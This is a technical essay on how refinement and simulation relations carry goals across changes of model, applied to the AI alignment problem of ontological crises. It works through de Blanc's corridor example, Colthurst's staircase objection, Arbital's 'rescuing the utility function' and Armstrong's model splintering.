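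Refinement preserves some goals that compare runs. For example, observational determinism requires that two runs that look the same to an ordinary user at the start continue to look the same. Removing runs cannot create a pair that violates this, so refinement preserves the property. A goal such as "give the same answer to two customers who differ only in name" has this form, provided that the old model already satisfies it. Because two runs are enough to show a violation, a verifier can run two copies of the system side by side and prove an ordinary safety property of the pair, a technique called self-composition. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extend it to a larger class of hyperproperties, including the security conditions they had come across.

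### Expected payoff against an opponent

Expected utility has the same weakness as secrecy. Suppose a shopkeeper flips a fair coin to decide which of two safes will hold the day's takings, and a burglar then opens one of them. The payoff is 0 if the burglar finds the money and 1 otherwise. In the abstract model, the burglar picks a safe before the coin falls, as an internal choice that the model leaves open. The expected payoff is 0.5 whichever safe the burglar picks.

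In the concrete model, the burglar watches through the window and chooses after the coin has landed. An observer sees the coin and then the opened safe, and the abstract model allows all four combinations of coin and safe. So the concrete system implements the abstract one, and a verifier can prove this with a prophecy variable that predicts the burglar's choice. But a burglar who has seen the coin always opens the right safe, so the expected payoff is 0.

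If the abstract model had not specified when the burglar chooses, a designer might still have arrived at 0.5 by treating the open choice as another coin flip. That figure would have had no basis, because an open choice has no probabilities, and the worst case would already have been 0, with the burglar choosing last. A designer who wants a figure that can survive refinement has to calculate the worst case.

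Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011), in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, found this problem in well-known algorithms. They studied objects in memory that several processes use at once. An object is atomic if each operation on it happens in a single instant. An implementation that takes many small steps is linearizable if each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its start and its end. Programmers had treated linearizable objects as safe replacements for atomic ones.

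One of their examples uses a register that initially holds 1. One process writes 2 to it, flips a fair coin, and then writes 0 or 2 depending on the result. Another process reads the register once. A scheduler chooses which process moves next and tries to minimize the value that the second process reads. If the register is atomic, the scheduler can do no better than an expected value of 1, which it gets by placing the read either before both writes or after both.

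The linearizable version stores the value as a row of bits, and the value is the number of the lowest bit set to 1. To write a value, a process sets that bit and then clears the bits below it. To read, it scans upwards to the first 1 and then scans back down, in case a lower bit has been set since. The scheduler lets the reader scan up as far as bit 1, then lets the writer take all its steps, then lets the reader scan back down. If the coin gave 0, the reader finds bit 0 set and returns 0. Otherwise it returns 1. The expected value is now 1/2.

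Each result is legitimate on its own. A read that returns 0 appears to happen after both writes, and a read that returns 1 appears to happen before them. But the apparent moment of the read depends on a coin flip that happens after the read has begun. The scheduler does not have to see the coin, since it follows the same fixed schedule either way. Randomised algorithms can lose other guarantees in the same way. Hadzilacos, Hu and Toueg (2020) show in *On Linearizability and the Termination of Randomized Algorithms* that an algorithm that terminates with probability 1 on atomic registers may fail to do so on linearizable ones.

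### Why the direction of the simulation matters

Golab and colleagues' remedy is strong linearizability, which requires the apparent order of operations to be fixed as a run proceeds and never revised by later events. They prove that under this condition, a scheduler that sees each coin flip as it happens gains nothing from the replacement. They also prove that no general condition of this kind exists for a weaker scheduler, which cannot act between a process's coin flip and that process's next operation.

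Attiya and Enea (2019) connect this with simulation in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*. Their condition, strong observational refinement, requires that for every scheduler of a program using the detailed object, some scheduler of the same program using the design produces the same set of visible runs. They show that this condition holds exactly when a forward simulation exists, and that strong linearizability is the special case in which the design is atomic.

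The burglar example shows why the direction of simulation matters. As with SendInt, a forward simulation would have to fix the choice before the burglar makes it, so only a backward simulation exists. A verifier who wants to preserve expected payoffs therefore can't use prophecy variables, even though the ordinary theory of refinement allows them.

Attiya and Enea considered only finite runs, and Derrick and colleagues used the stuck counter to show that their result fails once runs can be infinite. With the added progress condition, a forward simulation again implies strong observational refinement. The theorem also requires the design to satisfy the hyperproperty under every scheduler, including one that makes the choices the design leaves open. For example, a forward simulation exists from the program that outputs its secret to the specification that allows 0 or 1. The theorem does not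 protect the secret, because a scheduler can choose the output based on the secret, which makes the specification itself leak.

The condition is also hard to meet. *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications* (Lahav, 2025) calls strong linearizability "rarely achievable". *Using Linearizable Objects in Randomized Concurrent Programs* (Welch, 2022) reports that a register with several writers has no strongly linearizable implementation in message-passing systems, but that engineers can modify many existing implementations to come close to the probabilities of the atomic version.

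### Probabilistic simulation

The simulations described so far match steps without regard to how likely they are. An agent's world model gives probabilities, and probabilistic simulation takes them into account. In a system with both chance and open choices, each option available in a state leads to a probability distribution over next states. Suppose s is related to u, and s has an option with distribution μ. Then u must have an option with a distribution ν that matches μ, or must be able to produce one by choosing at random among its options. Two distributions match if one can divide up the probability into weights w(s′, u′) such that

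Σ_u′ w(s′, u′) = μ(s′) and Σ_s′ w(s′, u′) = ν(u′),

with w(s′, u′) above zero only where s′ is related to u′.

When the relation is a function φ, the condition is simply that the probability the old model gives to each old state equals the total probability the new model gives to the states φ maps to it. Suppose that in the old model, switching on the heater in a cold room makes it comfortable with probability 0.8 and leaves it cold with probability 0.2. In the new model, the room becomes comfortable throughout with probability 0.5, half hot and half cold with probability 0.3, and stays cold with probability 0.2. If φ classifies rooms by average temperature and maps the uneven room to "comfortable", the probabilities match, since 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

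They must also match at the next step. If the old model predicts that a comfortable room stays comfortable for an hour with probability 0.9, then the uneven room must lead, with probability 0.9, to states that φ sends to "comfortable". Hot and cold air mix, so the probability may well be different, and then the simulation fails. This calculation is exact, but a learned map would match only approximately, and its errors may build up over many steps.

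If a probabilistic simulation exists, and the same ban on endless stuttering applies, then every way of settling the new model's open choices corresponds to some way of settling the old model's that gives the same probabilities to the same sequences of old states. Upper limits on risk therefore carry over. If the room overheats with probability at most 1 percent in the old model, however its open choices are settled, the same is true in the new one. Guaranteed expected payoffs also carry over, because the worst case in the new model is at least as good as the worst case in the old.

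### How the seL4 team kept secrecy

Despite the refinement paradox, engineers can use refinement to prove secrecy if they choose the property and the specification carefully. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues did this in *seL4* for the kernel that Klein's team had proved functionally correct. The system divides programs into partitions. The property compares two runs whose starting states differ only in what a given partition is not allowed to learn. After the same number of steps, that partition's contents must be identical in both runs.

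This property survives refinement because a specification satisfies it only if it leaves open no choice whose outcome a user's program can see. An implementation could settle such a choice by looking at a secret. The original seL4 specification left several open, and in some places the C code made them using details of its own memory that the specification did not describe. The team rewrote the specification to state how the kernel makes these choices, then proved again that the C code refines it. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, while the secrecy proofs took about 26. Murray and colleagues still consider it worthwhile, since they estimate that working from the specification took about a tenth of the effort that working from the C code would have.

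The proof also exposed channels for sending signals, which surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so one partition could find out whether another still held a permission. The team dealt with this by assuming that the system starts with a spare copy of each shared permission, which nobody can delete.

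The result covers only what the formal model represents. The model has no fine-grained timing, so the proof does not rule out signals sent by taking slightly longer over a task. A privacy goal stated in an agent's old model would likewise cover only what that model represents.

It's less clear that an agent's designers could copy the method. The seL4 team could look at the finished kernel to see how it settled each choice, but a world model often leaves a choice open because nobody knows how it will turn out. The designers could tighten the old model after the new one arrives, but they would then be rewriting the model that gives the goal its meaning. It is safer to require from the start that the goal holds however the open choices turn out, though this rules out some acceptable plans.

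### What an agent could carry over

A further difficulty is that some of the open choices in a world model belong to the agent. If the agent is a shopkeeper, a refinement can safely remove a burglar's options but not the shopkeeper's. For a plan to carry over, the new model must have a counterpart for each action the plan uses, and the old model must allow for everything the environment can do in response in the new one. Computer scientists call a relation that meets both requirements an alternating simulation. The sound abstractions of Banihashemi and colleagues give a similar guarantee for plans, but in a setting without an opponent or probabilities.

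| Goal | Example | What the map needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The room never exceeds 30 degrees | Initial states and steps match |
| Eventually | The parcel arrives | The same, and no endless standing still |
| By a deadline | The parcel arrives by Friday | Steps match, and the old state includes the time |
| Same treatment across runs | Two customers who differ only in name get the same answer | Steps match, and the old model already settles the answer |
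| Still possible | The operator can switch the agent off | Matching in both directions |
| Limited risk | The room overheats with probability at most 1 percent | A probabilistic simulation |
| Highest expected utility | The best plan for keeping the room comfortable | Matching probabilities, and the same options for the agent in both models |

Refinement alone preserves the goals in the first four rows, under the stated conditions. These are mostly constraints on behaviour, and a safety team might be content to carry those over. The agents in the literature on ontological crises have goals of the last kind, and preserving these requires something close to a probabilistic bisimulation. This is a severe restriction, because if the two models match so exactly, the best plan in the new model is worth no more than the best plan in the old one. An agent usually adopts a better model in the hope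 of finding better plans, and in those cases no such match exists.

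## How did the first proposal map an agent's new model onto its old one?

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits a 2011 paper by de Blanc with the first definition of the problem. An agent usually adopts a new model because the old one predicted something wrongly, so the two will rarely match exactly. De Blanc therefore looks for the closest match. He gives a formula for how badly two models simulate each other, and a computer searches for the φ that minimizes it. He tries the method on one example, which is small enough to check by hand.

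### Two models as matrices

De Blanc uses finite state models, which are world models with a finite number of hidden states. The old and new models have the same possible actions and sensor readings, because de Blanc treats these as fixed features of the agent's body. For example, "move right" and "wall on the right" mean the same in both. The models may have nothing else in common, including their hidden states.

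A transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and an output matrix A describe the whole model. The entry in row i and column j of Tˣ is the probability of moving from state j to state i. A has a row for each reading and a column for each state. Every column of these matrices is a probability distribution. T₀ and A₀ belong to the old model, and T₁ and A₁ belong to the new one.

The map φ is a matrix of the same kind, with a row for each old state and a column for each new one. A column lists the probabilities with which φ sends that new state to the various old states, which makes φ a stochastic map. An ordinary function is the special case in which each column has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The translated goal gives a new state z the average

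(U∘φ)(z) = Σ_o φ(o | z) · U(o),

where o runs over the old states.

### What φ has to be like

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It must depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that one is the other with its states renamed, φ must be that renaming. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ must be nearly a renaming.

The second requirement seems unnecessary, since an agent has no reason to swap its model for an identical one, and de Blanc includes it mainly as a special case of the third. The argument for the third is that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality, and therefore they should resemble each other. This is plausible when the new model makes a small correction, but weaker when the old model was badly wrong.

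A renaming can be undone, so de Blanc adds a second stochastic map, from old states to new ones. It is called φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. The search adjusts both maps together, using φ⁻¹ to help find φ, and only φ is used to translate the goal.

### The quantity to minimise

The idea comes from bisimulation. One way to predict what action x does in a new state is to apply T₁ˣ directly. Another is to translate the state into the old model with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix form, the second method is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left. If the old model could simulate the new one perfectly, the two predictions would agree for every state and action. The same comparison in the other direction is between T₀ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹.

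To measure disagreement, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much an approximate distribution Q departs from a true distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i)).

It is zero when the two are equal. When P makes one outcome certain, the formula reduces to −ln q, where q is the probability that Q gave to that outcome. A q of one half costs 0.69, a q of one tenth costs 2.3, and a q of zero costs infinitely much. For two matrices, D is the sum of the divergences of their columns. The method then picks φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

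Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The two terms with A compare sensor readings. The paper's printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in those places, which cannot be right in general. φ⁻¹ has one column per old state and A₀ has one row per reading, so the product φ⁻¹A₀ exists only if there are as many readings as old states. The version above follows the paper's description in words, which requires A₀φ to be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ to be close to A₀.

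In the 2011 forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader complained that the paper never explains why it uses this divergence, for which D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P) usually differ. The asymmetry seems harmless here, because de Blanc specifies each model's own matrices as P and the detours as Q. This divergence is also common in a neighbouring field. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) describes several methods that use it to replace a large random process with a smaller one, some of which directly compare processes with different sets of states. Some of those methods use a divergence rate, an average over time, so states that the process visits often count for more. De Blanc instead gives every column equal weight, so a state that the agent will never enter can influence φ as much as the one it is usually in.

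Another reader in the same discussion thought the choice of ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that any specific algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". The experiment provides some evidence about whether this is true.

### The corridor

An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it in place. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end, so U is 1 at location 4 and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers the corridor has five locations.

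De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly still want to stand at the right end. One could argue, with some stretching, that it should stand one step short of the end, because that is the fourth location. Any other answer seems counterintuitive to him.

His program used hill climbing, which starts from random matrices, makes small changes, and keeps those that lower the total. It found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

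| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new model maps to the same end of the old one, and the middle location maps to old 2 or old 3 with about equal probability. U is 1 only at old 4, so the translated goal is the bottom row of the table. It gives 1 to the right end and 0 to the other four locations, in line with the first intuition.

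The companion φ⁻¹ sends the old ends to the new ends. It sends old 2 to new 2 with probability 0.715 and to new 3 with probability 0.270, and old 3 to new 4 with probability 0.715 and to new 3 with probability 0.283. De Blanc observes that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is true of the ends, but locations 2 and 4 of the new corridor come back as themselves with probability 0.715, and the middle location with probability only 0.276. It is more likely to come back as one of its neighbours. (One entry of the old-to-new-to-old product is also misprinted: the paper has 0.137 where multiplying the two matrices gives 0.001.)

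The divergence explains the even split. If φ sent the middle location wholly to old 2 and φ⁻¹ stayed the same, the detour for a step left from the middle would go to old 2, step left to old 1, and always come back as the left end. The true result, new location 2, would get probability zero and an infinite penalty. With the even split, the detour gives the true result a probability of about 0.36 for a step in either direction. For a step left, it still gives 0.51 to the left end, which the agent cannot reach from the middle in one move. This error does not affect the agent's predictions when it plans, because it plans with the new model and uses φ only to value the outcomes.

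### An exact map for the same corridor

A refinement mapping would send each new location to a single old one, and match each new step with an old step or a stuttering step. Whether the corridor has such a mapping depends on what counts as visible. The sensor reading must be visible, so new location 1 must go to old location 1, new 5 must go to old 4, and the three new locations between them must go to old 2 or old 3.

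Suppose each move is also a visible event, so a move in the new model must match a single move in the same direction in the old one. If the agent starts at the left end and moves right three times, new 2, 3 and 4 must map to old 2, 3 and 4 in turn. But the sensor shows the right end at old 4 and not at new 4, so no such map exists. Adding a history or prophecy variable would not help, because the visible behavior itself differs: the new model allows three moves right from the left end without the sensor showing the right end, and the old model does not. An agent could discover its mistake by observing this behavior.

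Now suppose that only the sensor reading is visible, and that stuttering is allowed. A step from new 1 to new 2 must go to an old step or to no step, and the only middle location that the agent can reach from old 1 is old 2. So new 2 goes to old 2, and by the same reasoning from the other end new 4 goes to old 3. The middle location can go to either, since old 2 and old 3 are neighbours. There are therefore exactly two maps that meet the conditions on visible parts, starting states and steps:

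- f₂ sends the middle location to old 2;
- f₃ sends the middle location to old 3.

The φ that the program found is 0.503 times f₂ plus 0.496 times f₃, up to rounding. This is almost exactly halfway between f₂ and f₃, the only two exact answers, even though the method doesn't use refinement.

However, the formula scores the published blend better than f₂ or f₃, the maps that match the steps. With natural logarithms, the published matrices give a total of about 6.9, where lower is better. The best possible choice of φ⁻¹ for f₂ gives about 7.3, and f₃ gives the same because the corridor is symmetrical. One reason is that half of the formula measures how well the old model can predict the new one in full detail, and no map back can restore a detail that the old model never had. Refinement does not require this. It also allows stuttering, whereas the formula compares one move with one move.

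f₂ and f₃ preserve statements about the sequence of locations, such as "the agent never gets from one end to the other without passing through old 2 and old 3". Because the moves are hidden, they do not preserve plans that count moves. "Move right three times" takes the agent from the left end to the right end in the old model but leaves it one step short in the new one. "Move right until the sensor shows the right end" works in both.

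### Two goals, three maps

The agent's choice of map makes no difference for the goal that de Blanc chose, because all three maps send only the right end to old 4. The agent might instead have had the goal of being at the third location, so that U is 1 at old 3 and 0 elsewhere.

| New location | "Right end", any map | "Third location", f₂ | "Third location", f₃ | "Third location", published φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
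| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under f₂, only new 4 counts as the third location. Under f₃, new 3 and new 4 both do. Under φ, the middle location, new 3, is worth about half as much as new 4. None of the three singles out the middle location, although it is third from the left and a person who heard the goal in words might well choose it. The sensor identifies the right end in both models, which fixes the translation of that end. It gives the same reading at old 2 and old 3, so only the moves can tell them apart, and the moves fit f₂ and f₃ equally well.

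The value 0.496 resembles an ordinary expected utility, but it is a compromise between two translations of the middle location, as old 2 or as old 3. No observation could show the agent which translation is right, because the old corridor does not exist. By contrast, a drone that gives probability one half to each of two addresses can check a street sign to find out which is right. Whether the compromise is reasonable depends on the goal. Partial credit may suit a goal of being near the third location, but it does not suit a goal that an agent either meets or fails.

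### Pacing

The corridor has no action for standing still. An agent can stay at either end by pushing against the wall, but anywhere else each move takes it to a neighbouring location. If its goal is to be at location 3 and it scores itself at every step, its average score in the old corridor can therefore be at most one half, which it gets by repeatedly stepping off location 3 and back.

In the new corridor, an agent can pace between locations 3 and 4 forever. f₃ maps both to old location 3, so the agent's run maps to one in which it stands still there and scores 1 at every step, twice what was possible in the old model. The same pacing averages about 0.75 under the published φ and 0.5 under f₂. But f₂ has the same problem elsewhere, because it maps pacing between new locations 2 and 3 to standing still at old location 2.

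A refinement mapping must also preserve liveness. The natural liveness condition for the old corridor is that an agent between the ends eventually changes location. An agent that paces forever between locations 3 and 4 of the new corridor breaks this condition under f₃, and one that paces forever between locations 2 and 3 breaks it under f₂. Since f₂ and f₃ were the only candidates, no refinement mapping exists on these states once liveness is required.

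A history variable fixes this by recording which side the agent came from when it entered the middle location. If it came from the left, the map sends the middle to old 3, and if it came from the right, to old 2. Pacing between new 2 and new 3, or between new 3 and new 4, then maps to pacing between old 2 and old 3. Every move into the middle location now maps to a move in the old corridor, and the best average for "third location" is one half, as it was in the old model.

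The translation is faithful, but the resulting goal is odd. Being in the middle of the corridor is worth 1 to an agent that walked in from the left and 0 to one that walked in from the right, which no designer would have specified. Matching the old model's behaviour exactly is evidently not the same as preserving the goal's purpose, although the other maps are not obviously better in this example.

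### Staircases

Thomas Colthurst raised a different objection in a 2018 post listed in LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* index. Suppose the old model has ten positions on a line, numbered 0 to 9, and U is the position's number, so the agent wants to reach 9. The new model has a hundred positions, 0 to 99, and φ drops the last digit. The translated goal then gives 3 to every position from 30 to 39 and jumps to 4 at position 40. Colthurst compares this with aliasing, the jagged edges that appear when a coarse grid represents something smooth, and doubts that the agent really wants a goal that rises in steps. A smooth version such as x/10, where x is the new position, seems closer to the point of the goal. With the stepped version, an agent at position 31 that looks only a few moves ahead sees no gain from moving, because the next improvement is nine steps away.

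Colthurst's remedy starts with a prior over utility functions, which ranks them by how reasonable they are before the old goal is considered. The agent then picks the highest-ranked function whose average over each group of new states equals the value of the old state they map to. Functions rank higher if they are smooth (states that one action can connect get similar values), if they respect the symmetries of the world, and if a short program can compute them. The constraint on averages would shift the line x/10 down by 0.45, because the numbers 3.0 to 3.9 average 3.45 instead of 3, but a constant shift does not affect any choice. Colthurst calls these rankings meta-preferences and says that naming them does not supply them, so the designer has to.

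A reply to the post pointed out that φ is stochastic, so the translated goal need not jump. If φ sends position 34 to old position 3 with probability 0.6 and to old position 4 with probability 0.4, position 34 is worth 3.4. This answers the objection to the general method but only partly answers it for the example, because positions 91 to 99 still can't be worth more than 9, the value of the best old state. The values could rise evenly from 0 to 9, by one eleventh at each position. More generally, no translation of the form U∘φ can rate a new state above the best state in the old model, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

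The reply also does not show that the minimisation would choose a smooth φ, though the corridor provides some evidence that it would. If U were the location's number, the published φ would give the five new locations the values 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. The exact maps would give 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, each with a flat step. In this case the blend is smoother than any refinement mapping could be, because a refinement mapping must assign each new state a single old one.

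Colthurst also questions the need to construct φ at all, because evidence strong enough to make a scientist change models usually suggests how the models correspond. Special relativity, for example, limited velocities to the speed of light and also gave a rule for adding them that agrees with the old rule at low speeds. That seems right for theories that people devise, but a model that an agent learns in training may not come with a rule relating it to the old one. In that case, a search like de Blanc's would be useful.

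### Limits that the paper concedes

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, defines it only for finite state models, and says it is computationally intractable for large ones. The corridor example required 40 numbers, 20 for each map. An old model with a thousand states and a new one with a million would require two billion. Hill climbing got stuck in local optima even with 40.

He also lists cases that the method doesn't cover. The agent's sensors or motors may change, which would remove the shared alphabets that connect the two models. The models may be continuous, or may have internal structure, such as objects and relations, that a flat list of states ignores. The models' time steps may also differ in length, which refinement mappings can handle with stuttering steps.

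De Blanc imagines a programmer writing down a family of possible models, specifying the utility function in one of them, and using the method to translate it to all the others before switching the agent on. The utility function would then already be defined in whatever model the agent ended up needing, provided that the family included that model. But a programmer who could list such models would already know much of what the agent was supposed to discover.

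The paper treats doubt about which model is right separately from doubt about which state the world is in, and leaves open, as a philosophical question, whether the two should be separated. One could instead use a single large model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and require the agent to generalise to the rest. Finding φ would then mean extending a function from a few points to many, which is close to the problem for which Colthurst wants a prior.

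Pärnpuu argues that "ontology identification" covers several problems of different difficulty, each of which needs its own methods. The corridor is an example of what the thesis calls a change of granularity, where a model of the same environment becomes more or less detailed. Another category is the warrantless goal, such as finding the sister of someone who turns out not to have one. The first proposal's method does not detect such goals. Each column of φ must add up to 1, so φ maps every new state to a mixture of old states. If the old model contained states in which the agent had found the sister, some new states may well receive credit for finding her.

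## What if the old model was wrong and not just coarse?

When a program has no refinement mapping to its design, even with auxiliary variables, engineers usually treat the design as the standard and change the code until it fits. An agent, however, adopts a new world model because it predicts better. If no mapping to the old model exists, the old model is probably at fault, and so are the terms in which the designers stated the goal. De Blanc's search for the closest match in the corridor measures closeness to a model that the agent already knows to be false.

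In practice, a design is not always the standard either. In *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007) observe that engineers often write an abstract model by working backwards from a detailed one and leaving out whatever refinement can easily put back. They call the model that captures all the requirements the "contracted model". In their example, the abstract system is a bag of numbers from which a user can draw any number, and the concrete system is a queue that returns the oldest number first. If the customer needs the numbers in order, the bag was only a sketch and the queue is closer to the real specification. An agent's old model may likewise have been a sketch of what its designers wanted. A software team can write down the contracted model, but nobody has done so for a goal like "keep people comfortable".

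### Recovered and dropped concepts

Physicists kept the concept of temperature when they adopted the kinetic theory. In a gas of single atoms, the mean kinetic energy of an atom is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. So φ can compute the mean kinetic energy from the speeds of all the atoms and return a temperature. The old laws about temperature hold almost exactly for the temperatures φ returns, and a goal about temperature carries over as U∘φ.

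Caloric is a harder case. Many eighteenth-century scientists thought heat was a fluid, caloric, that flows between bodies and cannot be created or destroyed. Here φ can map a body's thermal energy to its amount of caloric. The mapping works when a hot iron block cools in a bucket of water, because the water gains what the block loses. It fails when someone rubs two blocks together, because both get warmer and the old model does not allow the total amount of caloric to grow.

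The case of the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, is harder still. The goal "stay at rest relative to the ether" makes sense only if one state of motion counts as rest. Relativity treats all steady motions alike, so φ would have to pick one arbitrarily. A programmer could define rest by the frame in which the universe's background radiation looks most even, but the result would be a new goal that resembles the old one.

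In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong gives two more examples. The ancient Greek elements have no real successor in modern physics, although the prediction that a stone thrown into a pond will sink still holds. The everyday idea of hot and cold has two successors, the physical quantity and the neuroscience of how warmth feels. He warns that physics may be a misleading guide because its concepts tend to have a single clear successor.

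| Old concept | Successor | What φ can do |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Mean kinetic energy | Return a number that obeys the old laws closely |
| Caloric | Thermal energy | Match the old model's steps where there is no friction |
| Everyday warmth | A physical quantity and a sensation | Follow either one, which gives two translated goals |
| Ether | None | Make an arbitrary choice |

A dropped concept doesn't always cause a visible error. If the old model has states without ether, φ could map every new state to one of them. Every plan would then satisfy "never disturb the ether" and score the same on "maximise the ether". Both translated goals are well defined, but neither gives the agent a reason to prefer one plan to another.

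### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, proposes a default for such cases. If X turns out to be made of Y, someone who valued X should value Y in the same way. The entry imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of them conclude that warmth does not exist and that there is nothing left to value. The entry argues that physics alone cannot establish this, because the conclusion also depends on a value judgment that only the basic ingredients of the universe can be valuable.

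The entry's argument for the rescue is meant for people who are still undecided. It relies on their sense that it would be odd to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere, not on logical necessity. A person who has erased all feelings about warmth and a person who values the motion of particles are both consistent, and neither would want to become the other.

Suppose these people had also adopted the theory that caloric fluid makes warmth good. They could now give up on warmth, or look for the closest thing to caloric fluid, perhaps electricity. The entry prefers a third option, "rewind and rescue", which means going back to the feeling they had before the theory and translating that. It recommends the same for someone who believed that goodness is whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God.

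Rewinding means using φ to map the new model to one from before the mistake. This requires a record of the earlier goal. People still have the feelings that preceded their theories, but an agent that stores only its current model and utility function has no such record. Its designers would have to keep earlier versions of both, much as a verifier adds a history variable.

Arbital leaves open how far to rewind when values rest on a factual mistake. Belief in equal rights may have grown partly out of the belief that God created all souls equal, so a procedure that discarded everything with a factual mistake in its history might discard equal rights too. In other cases there may be no earlier stage to return to. The entry gives the example of aliens who are born with a sense that right action means obeying an all-knowing Hive Queen, and who then discover that she does not know everything.

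One reader commented on the entry that warmth as people experience it is basic and particle motion is only a model of it, so nothing needs rescuing. This is reasonable if people value the sensation, but the example was about people who want the outside world to be warm. William Gillis objects more broadly that some utility functions do not map coherently onto the physics of our universe, and that minds with them will not function. The first claim seems right for goals about the ether, but the second does not follow, because the diamond agent went on acting purposefully after its goal had lost nearly all its meaning.

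### Model splintering and generalised models

Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the features on which someone built a goal break down in a new model. To study this, he defines a generalised model as a pair (F, Q). F is a set of features, such as pressure or colour, each with its possible values. A world is a choice of values for each feature, and Q assigns probabilities to worlds. His first version also included a set of environments, the worlds in which the model is valid. Armstrong later dropped this set because Q can give probability zero to worlds outside it.

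The definition has no actions or time steps, and it covers any model in which knowing some features tells you something about others.

To compare an old model (F₀, Q₀) with a new one (F₁, Q₁), Armstrong uses a binary relation r, which pairs old worlds with the new worlds that could describe the same situation. For a set E₀ of old worlds, r(E₀) is the set of new worlds paired with at least one of them, and r⁻¹ works the same way in reverse. The relation is a morphism, or structure-preserving map, if for all sets E₀ and E₁

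Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) and Q₁(E₁) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(E₁)).

Suppose a room is cold with probability 0.4 and warm with probability 0.6 in the old model. The new model splits "warm" into dry, with probability 0.5, and humid, with probability 0.1. All the conditions hold, because 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the new model gave "cold" only 0.3, the first condition would fail for the set {cold}, because 0.4 is more than 0.3.

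Armstrong proved that whenever r is a morphism, there is a probability distribution over the paired worlds whose marginals are Q₀ and Q₁. *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) starts from this result. The distribution plays the same role as the weights w(s′, u′) in probabilistic simulation, except that a simulation needs weights at every step, while a morphism needs them only once, for whole worlds.

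A morphism can therefore connect only models that agree, which Newtonian mechanics and relativity do not. Armstrong's definition of refinement allows disagreement. It requires a function that maps some or all of the new worlds to old ones and covers every old world. The function must be a morphism for some substitute probability Q₁′ on the new worlds, and the real Q₁ must be better than Q₁′ in some relevant sense. But a suitable Q₁′ always exists, because one can divide each old world's probability in any way among the new worlds that map to it. If "better" just means more accurate, an accurate new model refines the old one under every such function, including absurd ones. The definition works only if "better" has a stricter meaning.

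### A reward that splinters

In Armstrong's main example, the old model is the ideal gas law under the ordinary conditions where it works. The law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. The new model adds the volume that the molecules occupy, so it can use the van der Waals equation, which differs from gas to gas. The map q drops this extra feature. Averaged over the types of gas, the new model is at least as accurate as the old one, so it counts as a refinement.

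A refactoring of a reward R is a reward R* on the new model such that R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every new world e that has an old counterpart. This is the translated goal U∘φ in different notation, except that it does not determine R* for new worlds without a counterpart. The reward splinters when it has several natural refactorings that disagree.

Suppose an agent looks after a cylinder that holds one mole of gas, and its reward is 1 while the temperature is at most 300 kelvin. In the old model, which uses the ideal gas law, this condition is equivalent to pressure times volume being at most 24.94 litre-bars. The table shows pressure times volume at exactly 300 kelvin under the van der Waals equation, using standard constants.

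| Gas | At 25 litres | At 1 litre |
|---|---|---|
| Helium | 24.97 | 25.52 |
| Nitrogen | 24.93 | 24.58 |
| Carbon dioxide | 24.84 | 22.42 |

At 25 litres, all three gases are within half a percent of the old prediction. At one litre, an agent that keeps helium at 300 kelvin earns the reward if the goal is about temperature, but not if it is about the product. With carbon dioxide, an agent that follows the product could let the temperature rise to about 329 kelvin. An agent that learned its reward from examples at 25 litres does not know which version of the goal is right, although a designer who wrote "temperature" does.

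Armstrong suggests that an agent should become cautious when its reward splinters, and ask people what they meant. In the AXRP interview he also suggests combining the candidate rewards so that none of them does very badly, for example by adding their logarithms. This is easy for the helium cylinder, because cooling it to 293 kelvin satisfies both versions. It does not work when the candidates are opposites. The interviewer's example is a wish for a high bank balance that might reverse once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at it.

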